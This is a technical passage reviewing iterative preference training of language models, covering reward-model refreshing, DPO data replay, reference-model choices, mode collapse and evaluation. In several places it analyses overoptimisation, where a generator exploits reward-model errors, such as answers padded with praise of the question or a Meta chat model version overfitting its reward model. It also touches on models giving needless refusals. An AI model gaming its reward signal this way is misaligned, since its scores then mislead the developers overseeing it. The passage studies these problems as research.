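The simulated labeller also applied the same standard in every round, so old labels were as valid as new ones, but human standards change. Nie and colleagues revised their annotators' questions throughout development in response to user feedback, new features and failures they had noticed. If a developer used to reward cautious refusals and now wants fewer of them, appending the old labels to the new ones trains the reward model on both standards.

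### Combining and refreshing reward models

Averaging old and new reward models may have helped so little because old models keep errors that later labels corrected. Suppose the first reward model scores answers 4 points too high when they open by praising the question, and the generator learns to write such answers. In the next round, labellers reject these answers, and the second reward model scores them correctly. The average still scores them 2 points too high, so training brings some of the praise back.

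Using the lowest score instead of the average removes that reward, but then a good kind of answer can get a low score because one old model never learned to recognise it. A single reward model trained on all the pairs avoids both problems if it has enough capacity, because it learns from the labels that corrected the error.

Averaging the weights takes no more computation during generator training than using a single reward model, whereas an ensemble requires running every member. Wolf and colleagues found that the two methods worked about equally well. Earlier work had reported that averaged weights did better, but Wolf and colleagues note that their own reward models came from different rounds, so they had learned from quite different responses.

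Developers also have to choose which weights a new reward model starts from. Wolf and colleagues started from the same checkpoint in every round. Touvron and colleagues started from checkpoints of the chat model so that the reward model would have the chat model's knowledge. They warn that a reward model lacking some of that knowledge might come to favour made-up facts. For Llama 3, Meta instead started from the pretrained model.

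*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists retraining and model merging among the known remedies for overoptimisation, but argues that most such methods still let the generator exploit the reward model's weaknesses during training. Refreshing the reward model between rounds corrects only the errors that the previous round exposed.

Version 12 of Meta's social chat model is a production example. The reward model rated its responses above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, when 50 to 65% was normal for successful versions, but in only 43.7% on conversations from internal testing. In the live test, the team's measure of engagement breadth rose by just 0.05%, and its measure of engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the generator had overfitted to the user conversations used to create the reward model's training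 data.

They then limited how much each version could change. The reward model had to give a new version a win rate below 65% over the previous one, with 60% as the target. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% win rate corresponds to a score gain of about 0.4 and 70.7% to about 0.9, so aiming for 60% instead of 70.7% roughly halves the step. Engagement rose again in versions 13 to 15, which stayed within the limit, but one bad version is weak evidence for where to set it.

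### Why Llama 3 used old pairs for only one of its models

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that Meta used mainly the latest batches of preference data for DPO because those pairs came from the best models of earlier rounds and were closer to what the model in training would write. For both DPO and the reward model, Meta kept only pairs in which annotators had rated the chosen response "better" or "significantly better".

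Meta trained the reward model on preference data from all rounds. In each round, Meta drew 10 to 30 responses per prompt, usually from the best recent model, and used the reward model to select one for supervised fine-tuning. The reward model needs broader data because it has to give low scores to bad answers of every kind, including kinds that have become rare.

In the earlier case, answers with a worked example became more common over three rounds. Only about 100 of the 10,000 pairs in the last batch compare two plain answers, while all three batches together have about 13,500 such pairs. Adding the old batches to the new one therefore teaches the reward model to judge plain answers and keeps all the new comparisons.

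If developers ran DPO on the same pooled data, 45% of the pairs would compare two plain answers, although only 10% of the generator's answers are now plain. A reward model, by contrast, affects the generator only through the responses that developers score with it, and these can all be new.

Each round started again from the pretrained model, so the model that entered DPO was not the one that had generated the latest pairs. Supervised fine-tuning on selected responses from recent models probably made it similar enough to those models for the pairs to be relevant.

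### Replaying old data

Training the generator on new data alone can make it lose skills. Through the third version of Llama 2's chat model, Touvron and colleagues fine-tuned each version only on the best responses sampled from the previous one. The third version was better overall but worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. They then added the best responses from all earlier versions. They report that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but they give no figures.

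Each version started from the base model, so the loss of rhyming ability more likely came through the data than from the forgetting that often occurs when a neural network continues training on new data. If one version's selected responses contain few good rhymes, the next version has few examples to learn rhyming from.

For DPO, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, tested how much old data to replay. Their method, DICE, starts from a model that has already had DPO training on UltraFeedback. Each round works as follows:

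1. The current generator writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. Each response gets the score that DPO implies, $\beta\log(\pi_{\text{now}}/\pi_{\text{before}})$, minus a penalty for length. Here $\pi_{\text{now}}$ is the current generator and $\pi_{\text{before}}$ the model it was trained from.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a new pair.
4. DPO trains on a mixture of new pairs and original UltraFeedback pairs, about 9,600 in total, with the current generator as reference.

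The table gives the best length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate over two rounds.

| Share of original pairs (%) | Zephyr-7B (%) | Llama-3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before DICE | 12.7 | 18.2 |
| 0 | 18.9 | 26.9 |
| 10 | – | 27.6 |
| 25 | 17.9 | 24.8 |
| 50 | 20.7 | 23.6 |
| 75 | 16.9 | 22.6 |
| 100 | 13.4 | 22.5 |

The best share of old data to replay was 50% for Zephyr and 10% for Llama-3. Chen and colleagues suggest that Llama-3 needs less old data because its own responses are better. However, Llama-3's small gain from replay is within the noise, and it scored 39.1% on Arena-Hard both with 10% replay and with none. Zephyr did worse with 25% replay than with none, so its results do not improve steadily up to 50%.

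Replay made almost no difference to Zephyr in the first round, when it reached 18.9% without replay and 19.0% with half the data replayed. In the second round, the version with replay improved to 20.7%, while the one without it did not exceed 18.9%. This is probably because the second round's labels come from the change the first round made to the model. That change reflects only the model's own judgments unless the first round also replays UltraFeedback data, whose labels came from GPT-4.

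Old pairs alone worked worse than new ones. In a second round on the original pairs, Zephyr fell to about 5%, well below its starting point, whether or not the reference model changed. Llama-3 improved slightly. Replay also did not keep DICE improving for long, and in a third round Zephyr dropped from 20.7% to 14.0% and Llama-3 from 27.6% to 20.6%. Chen and colleagues suspect that using the same prompts in every round contributed.

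Replayed pairs can also count twice. If labellers prefer one answer 60% of the time, DPO trained to the optimum raises that answer's implied score advantage to 0.41. If the latest model then becomes the reference, the implied advantage resets to zero, and a second round on the same pair adds another 0.41. The generator then behaves as if 69% of labellers had preferred that answer. Keeping the original reference avoids this, because a pair the generator has already learned then has little further effect.

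A developer can also reuse old data to protect abilities outside the current goal. Nie and colleagues mixed Llama 3.1's original training data into supervised fine-tuning and DPO to maintain performance on standard benchmarks, while reinforcement learning focused on engagement.

### Restart, continue or interpolate

Continuing from the latest generator keeps everything it has learned, including its mistakes. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, generators that continued were overoptimised after the first and second rounds, then failed to recover. Results improved every round when the researchers sampled pairs the same way but restarted from the SFT model. They also blame falling entropy, because prolonged training had made the generator's responses less varied and left reinforcement learning with fewer alternatives to reward.

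Interpolation is a compromise. If $\theta^{\text{start}}_{k-1}$ are the weights with which the previous round began and $\theta_{k-1}$ those with which it ended, the next round begins from

$$\theta^{\text{start}}_{k}=(1-\eta)\,\theta^{\text{start}}_{k-1}+\eta\,\theta_{k-1}.$$

Setting $\eta=1$ continues from the latest model, and $\eta=0$ restarts every round. Intermediate values keep part of each round's progress and undo part of its damage. Interpolation worked better with larger reward models, probably because they guided training better and let less overoptimisation build up.

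Changing the starting weights usually changes the reference model too, so it can be unclear which change matters. In these experiments, it was probably the starting weights. Wolf and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0001, so even a KL divergence of 200 nats lowered the score by only 0.02, too little to keep the generator near any reference. The DPO experiments on personality traits also favoured restarting, but the effects of the two changes can't be separated there.

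The disadvantage of restarting from the first model is that each round has to repeat the training of the earlier ones, and the generator can improve only as much as one round of training allows. Developers can reduce this problem by carrying progress over in the data. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes sampling from the updated model and then fine-tuning the first model on the best responses collected along the way. This was far more sample-efficient than always sampling from the first model.

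Meta's production recipes for Llama 2, Llama 3 and the social chat model also started each version from a base or earlier general model and trained it on responses written by more recent models. Nie and colleagues rebuild this set of responses for every version, and some come from a parallel series of 405-billion-parameter models that are too large to deploy. Restarting removes bad habits stored in the weights, but an overoptimised response that passes selection into the training data can still teach them to the next version.

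### Fixed, moving and merged reference models

A fixed reference model gives every round the same limit, while using the latest model as the reference lets the effect of the scores compound across rounds. A merged reference falls between the two because it averages the weights of several models from the run.

The earlier formula for the optimum gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose the scores stay the same, every round reaches its optimum, and averaging weights has the same effect as averaging log-probabilities, which is a fair approximation for models that are close together. The generator after round $t$ is then $\pi_t\propto\pi_0\,e^{a_t r/\beta}$, where $a_t$ measures how many times over the scores have been applied. Each round adds 1 to the reference model's own value of $a$. With an equal average of all models so far as the reference,

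$$a_t=1+\frac{a_0+a_1+\dots+a_{t-1}}{t}=1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1t,\qquad a_0=0.$$

| Reference model | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | $a_{10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the starting model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moving average, 10% from each new model | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Equal average of all models so far | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Latest model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

Merging therefore slows the drift but does not stop it. Nie and colleagues use a moving average of the initial and intermediate checkpoints as the reference in reinforcement learning.

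*TPMM-DPO*, published in May 2026, merges earlier models and learns how large a share each should have. The models stay frozen, and training adjusts only the shares so that the merged model gives chosen responses a higher probability than rejected ones. An extra term in the training objective favors spreading the shares out. Without it, nearly all of the merge came from a single model, and the win rate over the SFT model fell from 68.4% to 63.0%.

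A 13-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels. By default, the researchers reversed 10% of them at random to imitate human error. In the table, the first two result columns give length-corrected win rates against GPT-4.1-nano, and the last two give raw win rates against the SFT model.

| Reference for the next round in *TPMM-DPO* | Round 2, against GPT-4.1-nano (%) | Round 3, against GPT-4.1-nano (%) | Round 3, over SFT (%) | Round 3, over SFT, no labels reversed (%) |
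|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 28.7 | 23.4 | 59.7 | 63.9 |
| Equal average | – | 31.6 | 63.7 | – |
| Learned average | – | 38.8 | 68.4 | 70.8 |

With the latest model as reference, performance fell in the third round, in large part because of wrong labels. When no labels were reversed, the same method kept improving, with win rates over SFT of 58.2%, 62.0% and 63.9%. rDPO, an existing method that corrects the loss for a known rate of reversed labels, reached 65.9% on the noisy data without merging. Merging also helped when no labels were reversed, leading by 7 points.

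Merging still led by 58.9% to 53.2% in the third round when 30% of the labels were reversed. When half were reversed, the labels carried no information about preferences, and both methods ended at about 50%. The study does not report three rounds with the SFT model as a fixed reference, so it shows that merging beats using the latest model as the reference, but not that it beats the simpler choice of keeping the reference fixed.

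### How many pairs per round

For a given total number of pairs, smaller rounds mean fresher data. Shen and colleagues tested this with Mistral-7B by holding the total constant and varying the number of pairs per round. More rounds with fewer pairs gave a higher peak and more stable training, but below a certain size the gains became marginal. They chose 20,000 pairs per round, or about 78 updates at their batch size of 256. Smaller rounds also require more switching between generating and training, which makes an efficient system harder to build.

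The experiment does not isolate the effect of fresh data, because the reference model also changed each round. More rounds therefore weakened the overall penalty, which could explain part of the higher peak. A weaker penalty would also fit the longer answers Shen and colleagues saw as training went on.

Their labels came from an automatic reward model, so small rounds did not make labelling slower or more expensive. With human labels, and with each batch replacing the one before, small rounds have the further drawback of a larger final error. In the coverage theorem, this error shrinks with the square root of the last batch's size, so splitting 60,000 pairs into twelve rounds instead of three doubles it. If a reward model learns from all the pairs collected so far, the earlier labels continue to reduce the error, and the rounds can be smaller.

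Developers also don't have to train a new generator for every batch of labels, and Meta didn't for Llama 2. The reward model could still learn from each new batch between generator versions, and Touvron and colleagues found that its accuracy had not levelled off even after training on all their data.

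## Mode collapse over many rounds

No matter how developers divide the data between rounds, the generator keeps learning from earlier versions' responses, which tend to become less varied. Selection is one cause, because training favours high-scoring responses and makes the others rarer each round. But a model can also lose variety by imitating its own output without any selection.

### Retraining without selection

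Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, trained a small language model on 10,000 logical expressions that all evaluate to true. They sampled 10,000 expressions from it, trained a new model from scratch on those, and repeated this for 50 generations. The share of true expressions dropped by about 20% in the first generation but reached 100% by the sixth. The number of distinct expressions held steady for about ten generations, then dropped to around 400 by the 15th and to a single expression by the 39th.

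Chance alone can't explain such a fast collapse. If a model reproduces its training data exactly and learns from $n$ of its predecessor's responses, the probability that two random responses differ shrinks by a factor of $1-1/n$ per generation. With $n=10{,}000$, that probability would fall by only 0.5% after 50 generations. A more likely cause is the sampling temperature of 0.8, which raises each token's probability to the power 1.25 before rescaling. Over ten generations this compounds to a power of 9.3, enough to turn a 60:40 choice between two tokens into 98:2.

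Chance can still determine which kind of output becomes more common. Five runs started with equal numbers of true and false expressions in the first dataset. Within ten generations, two moved towards true expressions and one towards false ones, while two stayed evenly split.

Fresh data slowed the loss of variety. In datasets that grew each generation, variety fell by about 36% over 50 generations when the model generated all the additions, and by about 11% when a quarter of the additions were fresh. Briesch and colleagues expect variety to reach zero eventually in every setting they tested. However, a model that fits its data can't lose all its variety if a fixed share of those data is always fresh and varied.

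### How repeated selection narrows the output

Preference training adds selection to this loop. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a simple version:

1. The current generator $p_t$ writes $K$ responses.
2. A labeller picks one, with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is the score of response $x$. With $K=2$ this is the Bradley-Terry model.
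3. The next generator, $p_{t+1}$, learns to imitate the picks.

If the imitation is perfect, each round multiplies the probability of $x$ by

$$H(x)=K\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+S}\right],$$

where $S$ is the sum of $e^r$ over the other $K-1$ candidates. With many candidates, the denominator approaches $K$ times the average of $e^r$, which leaves

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_t(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{\,t\,r(x)}.$$

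Each round thus multiplies a response's probability by $e$ raised to its score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a generator gives three types of response, with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 and starting shares of 70%, 25% and 5%.

| Rounds | Score 0 (%) | Score 0.5 (%) | Score 1 (%) | Chance that two responses differ in type (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 25 | 5 | 45 |
| 1 | 56 | 33 | 11 | 56 |
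| 2 | 40 | 39 | 21 | 64 |
| 4 | 13 | 35 | 52 | 59 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 3 | 97 | 6 |

Variety rises at first because selection lowers the probability of the most common type. A developer who checked only the first two rounds would see the output become more diverse, but the same process later removes nearly all the variety.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the spread of scores must eventually vanish. If $r_*$ is the highest score, the average of $e^r$ rises each round by at least

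$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}.$$

The average can't exceed $e^{r_*}$, so its increases have a finite sum and the variance must fall to zero. In the limit, only the responses with the highest score remain, in their original proportions. Even with a score gap of 0.01, the odds in favour of the higher-scoring response grow by a factor of $e$ every 100 rounds.

Choosing between two candidates slows this down because $H(x)$ cannot exceed $K$. In the same example with $K=2$, the shares are about 43%, 40% and 17% after four rounds and 7%, 36% and 56% after ten.

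Ferbach and colleagues also tested the loop on a generator of small images in ten categories. When the score was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. They then used the classifier's confidence in its top category as the score. This score was not designed to favour any category, but the classifier is more confident about some than others, and the categories' shares of the output grew steadily more unequal.

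### Fixed and moving references

DPO narrows the output in the same way if training reaches its optimum. If each round uses the latest model as the reference (a moving reference), the effective penalty falls to $\beta/T$ after $T$ rounds, while a fixed reference keeps it at $\beta$. Selection from many candidates corresponds to a moving reference with $\beta=1$.

A fixed reference doesn't guarantee variety, however. At $\beta=0.1$, one round of DPO multiplies probabilities by $e^{10r}$, the same as ten rounds of selection. In the example above, the top-scoring type would grow from 5% to 97% of responses in one round. Its share would stay at 97% with a fixed reference, but would rise to 99.98% in the next round with a moving one. To limit the share to 52%, its level after four rounds of selection, a developer would need $\beta=0.25$ with a fixed reference. Real training usually stops short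 of the optimum, so these numbers overstate the speed of the collapse.

The penalty also preserves variety among equally good responses. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that without the penalty, giving all the probability to one of several top-scoring responses is as good as spreading it among them. With the penalty, responses with equal scores keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model.

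### The labellers' taste for familiar text

That protection fails if labellers score equally good responses differently. For example, labellers tend to prefer responses that are more likely under a base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct, which researchers call *typicality bias*. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), which reviews the evidence for this bias, notes that even a perfectly estimated reward model can preserve it and that collecting more preference data doesn't remove it.

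A small bias can have a large effect over many rounds. Suppose labellers add $a\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$ to the true quality of a response, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. For equally good responses, $T$ rounds of DPO with a moving reference then lead to a generator $\pi_T$ with

$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)^{\,1+aT/\beta}.$$

If $a=0.05$, labellers pick a response that is ten times as likely as an equally good alternative only 53% of the time. But with $\beta=0.1$, a 60:40 split between two equally good responses becomes 65:35 after one round and 92:8 after ten.

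Language models used as judges often favour predictable text too. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but hardly changes which text it prefers as a judge. This suggests that when a model judges its own outputs, the push towards predictable text stays roughly constant from round to round, though it would still add up, as in the formula.

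### How much variety language models lose

Lanchantin and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the name Astrid more than 10% of the time when asked for a random person's first name, birthplace and job. Further DPO training made the answers less varied, and online DPO reduced variety more than offline DPO did. Online training draws its pairs from the current model, so the training data become less varied as the model's output does.

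*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reviews measurements at different stages of training. In one study, supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After alignment, the sampled answers all had the same meaning for 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Some of that agreement may be an improvement, since the questions have correct answers. Another study traced a stock pattern in generated fiction, involving a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Training a model to imitate examples can therefore also narrow its output.

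*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also found that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and dataset. Not every fixed habit comes from preference training, either. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), most of the models tested preferred option C when all four options were blank, and the benchmark does not trace this preference to any training stage.

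Most of these measurements compare a model before and after a single course of training. There is much less evidence on language models trained for ten or more rounds, where the theory predicts the greatest losses.

### Mixing in reference data

The most direct remedy is to include data from a fixed source in every round, such as human-written responses or samples from the starting model. If a share $\alpha$ of the training data comes from this source, whose distribution is $p_{\text{ref}}$, and the rest from selected responses, the next generator gives response $x$ with probability

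$$\alpha\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)+(1-\alpha)\,H(x)\,p_t(x).$$

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, derive the limit for many candidates. Without random differences between labellers, it is

$$p_*(x)=\frac{\alpha\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{1-(1-\alpha)\,e^{r(x)}/c},$$

where $c$ is the average of $e^r$ in the limit. The table applies this to the three types of response, with the starting model as the source of reference data.

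| Reference data in each round (%) | Score 0 (%) | Score 0.5 (%) | Score 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 11 | 6 | 83 |
| 50 | 52 | 27 | 21 |
| 100 | 70 | 25 | 5 |

Even 10% keeps every type in the mixture, but it also keeps the responses labellers like least. With 50%, more than half the output still has the lowest score. A source with several kinds of good response would preserve variety with less loss of quality.

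Reference data also make the result less sensitive to errors in the scores. Suppose two responses score 1 and 0.99. Without reference data, the model eventually produces only the first, but an error of 0.02 in one score could make it produce only the second. Zhao and colleagues prove that, without reference data, arbitrarily small changes in the scores can lead to completely different limits.

For a finite number $K$ of candidates, they guarantee a unique and stable limit if the share of reference data, $\alpha$, is greater than $(K-1)/K$. That threshold is 50% with two candidates and about 94% with 16. Above it, if no score changes by more than $\eta$, the probability of any set of responses changes by at most $\eta\rho/(4(1-\rho))$, where $\rho=K(1-\alpha)$. With two candidates, 75% reference data and $\eta=0.1$, that is 2.5 percentage points. Whether smaller shares would also guarantee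 convergence is an open question.

Less real data can be enough in practice. When two thirds of the training images in Ferbach and colleagues' experiment were real, the ten categories kept roughly equal shares, and the average score still rose before levelling off.

### Selecting under several preferences

Another remedy is to alternate between different preferences. Disagreement among labellers doesn't preserve variety by itself. When Zhao and colleagues let labellers' opinions vary independently from response to response, the output still collapses without reference data, because the opinions average into a single score for each response.

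Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, instead apply one group's preferences to all the candidates in a comparison. They use score $r_1$ with probability $q$ and $r_2$ otherwise. With many candidates, each round multiplies the probability of $x$ by

$$\frac{q}{Z_1}\,e^{r_1(x)}+\frac{1-q}{Z_2}\,e^{r_2(x)},$$

where $Z_i$ is the average of $e^{r_i}$ over the current responses. If one group's favourites become rare, that group's $Z_i$ falls, which increases the boost its remaining favourites receive. This keeps them from disappearing.

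For example, suppose one group prefers concise answers and the other prefers detailed ones, and each scores its favourite 2 and the alternative 0. If the first group decides 60% of the comparisons, the share of concise answers settles at 63%. If a developer instead averaged the groups' scores, concise answers would score 0.4 higher, and repeated selection would eventually eliminate the detailed ones.

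The result depends on several conditions:

- **The starting model must already give both kinds of response.** Selection can't create a response that never appears.
- **The preferences must be far enough apart.** If each group scores the other's favourites at least $\Delta$ below its own, the theorem measures the overlap by approximately $\kappa=e^{-\Delta}$. The final share of the first group's favourites then lies between $(q-\kappa)/(1-\kappa)$ and $q/(1-\kappa)$. For $\Delta=2$ and $q=0.5$, this is between 42% and 58%. For $q=0.1$ the lower limit is zero, so the theorem offers a small minority no protection.
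- **No compromise may be too popular.** If the two groups have equal influence in the example above, an answer that both score above 1.43 keeps growing until it replaces both favourites. That may be a good result, because everyone then always gets an answer they like fairly well.

Falahati and colleagues found this kind of transition in simulations with simple two-dimensional data. When the two groups' optima were far apart, both remained in the output, but when they were less than about 2 apart, they merged into a compromise.

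They also ran 25 rounds with an image generator, using scores that each favoured one of ten categories. They measured variety by entropy, which is 2.30 when all ten categories are equally common. Entropy ended at 0.03 with one preference, 1.10 with two used equally and 1.69 with five. More preferences produced more categories because each score favoured a different one. With two preferences used in a 30:70 ratio, entropy was only 0.04. For well-separated preferences, the theorem predicts a 30:70 mixture, which has an entropy of 0.61, so the minority preference's share fell well below the prediction.

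Selection under several preferences also preserves only the differences that the chosen scores measure. In another experiment, the researchers used learned models of image quality. When they left out the aesthetics model, the spread of aesthetic scores collapsed about as much as with a single preference.

Their closest test to preference training ran Qwen-2.5-1.5B for 30 rounds. In each round, the model generated 500 responses to UltraFeedback prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned it on responses selected with guidance from a helpfulness model or a safety model. About 60% of two-word sequences in the output were distinct when the two guiding models had equal influence, compared with 47 to 49% when either was used alone. Selecting for only one of the two qualities reduced the other. However, helpfulness and safety are often compatible, so this setup doesn't closely match the theorem's separate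 groups of favourites.

### Diversity, equal influence and the starting point

An earlier theorem from the same group seems to rule out such a balance. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, consider a loop in which a model's owner selects responses for training, and the public then selects from the new model's output. The public's choices join the data for the next round. The outcome depends on which responses each side likes best:

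- If they have the same favourites, only those survive.
- If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared ones survive.
- If they have no favourites in common, the owner's survive, and the public's preferences decide which of those remain.

In a test with GPT-2 where the public wanted longer responses than the owner did, response length first moved towards the owner's preference and then rose slightly, to around four words.

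When the owner's and the public's favourites differ, a developer might want three properties, but according to the theorem, no loop that selects with the Bradley-Terry model can have them all. *Full coverage* means that the responses only the owner ranks highest and those only the public ranks highest both keep a positive share. *Symmetric influence* means that swapping the two sides' preferences leaves the result unchanged. *Independence from the starting distribution* means that all starting models that can produce every possible response lead to the same result.

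This claim is too broad. If there are two kinds of answer and two equally influential groups take turns at random, the loop from the concise-and-detailed example converges to a 50:50 mixture from any starting model that gives both kinds. That mixture includes both groups' favourites, treats the groups equally and does not depend on the starting shares. The trade-off therefore applies to loops in which responses must pass one side's selection before they reach the other's.

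Even with turn-taking, the outcome can still depend partly on the starting model. If a group likes several responses equally, selection doesn't distinguish between them, so their relative shares come from the starting model.

### Preferring rare responses that are good

Developers can also favour variety when they choose pairs. Diverse Preference Optimization, or DivPO, keeps the ordinary DPO loss but changes how the pairs are made:

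1. Sample a pool of responses to a prompt and score them with a reward model.
2. Put responses near the top score into one group and responses near the bottom score into another. A threshold sets the width of both groups as a percentage of the range of scores.
3. Choose the most unusual response in the high-scoring group.
4. Reject the most typical response in the low-scoring group.

If scores range from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 10%, the chosen response must score at least 9 and the rejected one at most 1. A threshold of zero gives the usual pairing of best and worst. Developers can measure how unusual a response is by its probability under the model, the frequency of its words or a language model's judgement. When a rare response becomes common, it is no longer the most unusual, so the method stops favouring it.

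In the test of generating random people, every correctly formatted answer received the same score, so most DivPO pairs could contrast a rare answer with a common one. Online DivPO produced up to 30% more variety than the starting model. Compared with online DPO, it produced up to 45.6% more variety and better quality. On a story-writing task, Lanchantin and colleagues report 74.6% more variety with a similar win rate.

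*DIVE* (2025), a method for training a model repeatedly on its own solutions, also selects varied responses. In preliminary experiments, the variety of the responses selected for training mattered more than the variety of the whole pool. The method removes extreme outliers before maximising variety, because unusual responses are often bad. *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) similarly sends annotators only a varied, high-quality subset of responses to label.

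All these methods need a reliable check on quality. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites evidence that text sampled to be improbable is often defective, and that raising the temperature increases incoherence more than novelty. If a reward model misses an error that few responses contain, DivPO will tend to choose responses with that error.

### Where the theory departs from practice

The formulas assume that each generator reproduces the selected distribution exactly. Under that assumption, a response that starts at 0.1% and scores 1 point above all others reaches 96% after ten rounds. But a batch of 500 random responses has a 61% chance of not containing it, and the next generator may then stop producing it. A real loop can therefore collapse onto a worse response than the theory predicts.

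The theory also assumes that the model has unlimited capacity, so the probability of each response can change independently. In a neural network, training on one response changes the probability of many others. This can spread a stock name or phrase to unrelated prompts, but it can also bring back a response missing from the last batch.

The third unrealistic assumption is that scores stay fixed. Labellers may tire of a phrase and start to reject it, and users' preferences can also adapt to the model's output. But new labels don't necessarily restore variety. Variety is a property of the whole set of responses, so a labeller who compares two stories can't see that the same name appears in a tenth of the others.

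Models may also learn from one another's output. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) analyse two models that train on a mixture of real data and responses from both. More human selection consistently improves alignment with users' preferences in a single isolated loop, but the effect can weaken or reverse when two models interact.

### When less variety is better

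If a question has one correct answer, training is meant to make the model concentrate on it. In Briesch and colleagues' experiment, correctness rose while variety fell, and many of the lost expressions were false. For factual questions, a developer should therefore measure the variety of correct answers, such as different explanations or proofs, separately from the variety of all answers.

Even on open-ended tasks, responses can be too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares a model's variety with that of a target set of responses, so both too much and too little variety count as errors. The right amount depends on the use. For example, a user may want every summary in the same format but want 20 story ideas to differ from one another.

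Another reason to keep more variety than users need during training is that the next round can only compare responses the generator still produces. Lowering the sampling temperature after training can make a varied model more consistent, but restoring lost variety is harder. When Lanchantin and colleagues adjusted the temperature to get more varied personas from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, quality declined sharply.

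## Telling whether a round helped

Developers need to check each new model before they build the next round on it, because lost variety and skills damaged by training are hard to restore. The easiest check is the score from the labeller that supplied the training data, but a rise in that score is weak evidence that the model has improved.

Suppose a reward model agrees with careful human judgment on 70% of pairs and its errors are random. If a new version really beats the old one in 60% of comparisons, its win rate according to the reward model will be $0.7\times0.6+0.3\times0.4=54\%$. Random errors pull the result towards 50%, and no version can score above 70%. With overoptimisation, the errors are no longer random, because they increasingly favour the new version.

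The DPO loss on held-out pairs is a poor substitute for win rate. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports that checkpoints with a higher loss tended to have better win rates, so stopping at the lowest loss selected a worse model. This may be because the loss depends on the model's confidence as well as its ranking. If a model ranks 60% of pairs correctly, all by the same margin, its loss is lowest at a margin of 0.41. Increasing the margin beyond that raises the loss without changing the ranking.

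### Checks that do not depend on the training labeller

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out labeller | Responses that exploit the training labeller's errors | Errors that both labellers share |
| Frozen prompt set | Changes in the model, separate from changes in the prompts | Failures on new kinds of request |
| Fresh human comparisons | Changes in quality that people notice | Small changes, and errors that few people notice |
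| Variety among samples | Narrowing that average scores hide | Whether the lost responses were any good |
| Skills outside the training data | Damage to abilities that nobody was training | Abilities for which there is no test |

One reason to keep the prompt set frozen is that reward scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt, so changing the prompts can by itself change the average score. At Meta, Nie and colleagues found that longer conversations got systematically lower scores. When they selected the prompts with the lowest average scores to find difficult ones, role-play and romantic conversations were overrepresented by a factor of four. They instead chose prompts whose responses varied widely in score.

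Human comparisons need large samples to detect small improvements. With 2,500 comparisons, a true win rate of 52% is two standard errors above 50%, but a test of that size would still miss the difference about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 4,900 comparisons.

Noisy labels make it harder to tell whether a round helped. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. On pairs where all three agreed, training raised the accuracy of the pointwise reward model, which scores one response at a time, from 66.8% to about 71%. Measured against one randomly chosen label per pair, the change was between −0.1 and 1.2 points. If each label is right with probability $q$, the measured gain is the real gain multiplied by $2q-1$, so a gain of 4.1 points looks like 1.2 when $q$ is 65%. Single labels were good enough for training, where errors average out over many pairs. A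 developer with a limited budget can therefore save repeated labels for evaluation, although unanimous pairs are also easier than average.

### Fifteen versions of a social chat model

The CharacterFlywheel project at Meta used most of these checks. The team built seven versions of its model before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more by April 2025. In each cycle, the team tested candidate models with standard benchmarks, reward-model comparisons on conversations kept out of training, and measures of specific faults such as unnecessary refusals.

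Before the launch, annotators also chatted with two successive versions of the model at once and picked the better response at each turn. The conversation then continued from one of the two responses, chosen at random, so that the history would not favour either version. From version 2 to version 7, each new version won between 50.2% and 52.5% of these comparisons with its predecessor. The reward model's estimates of these win rates were higher, at 53.6% to 57.6%.

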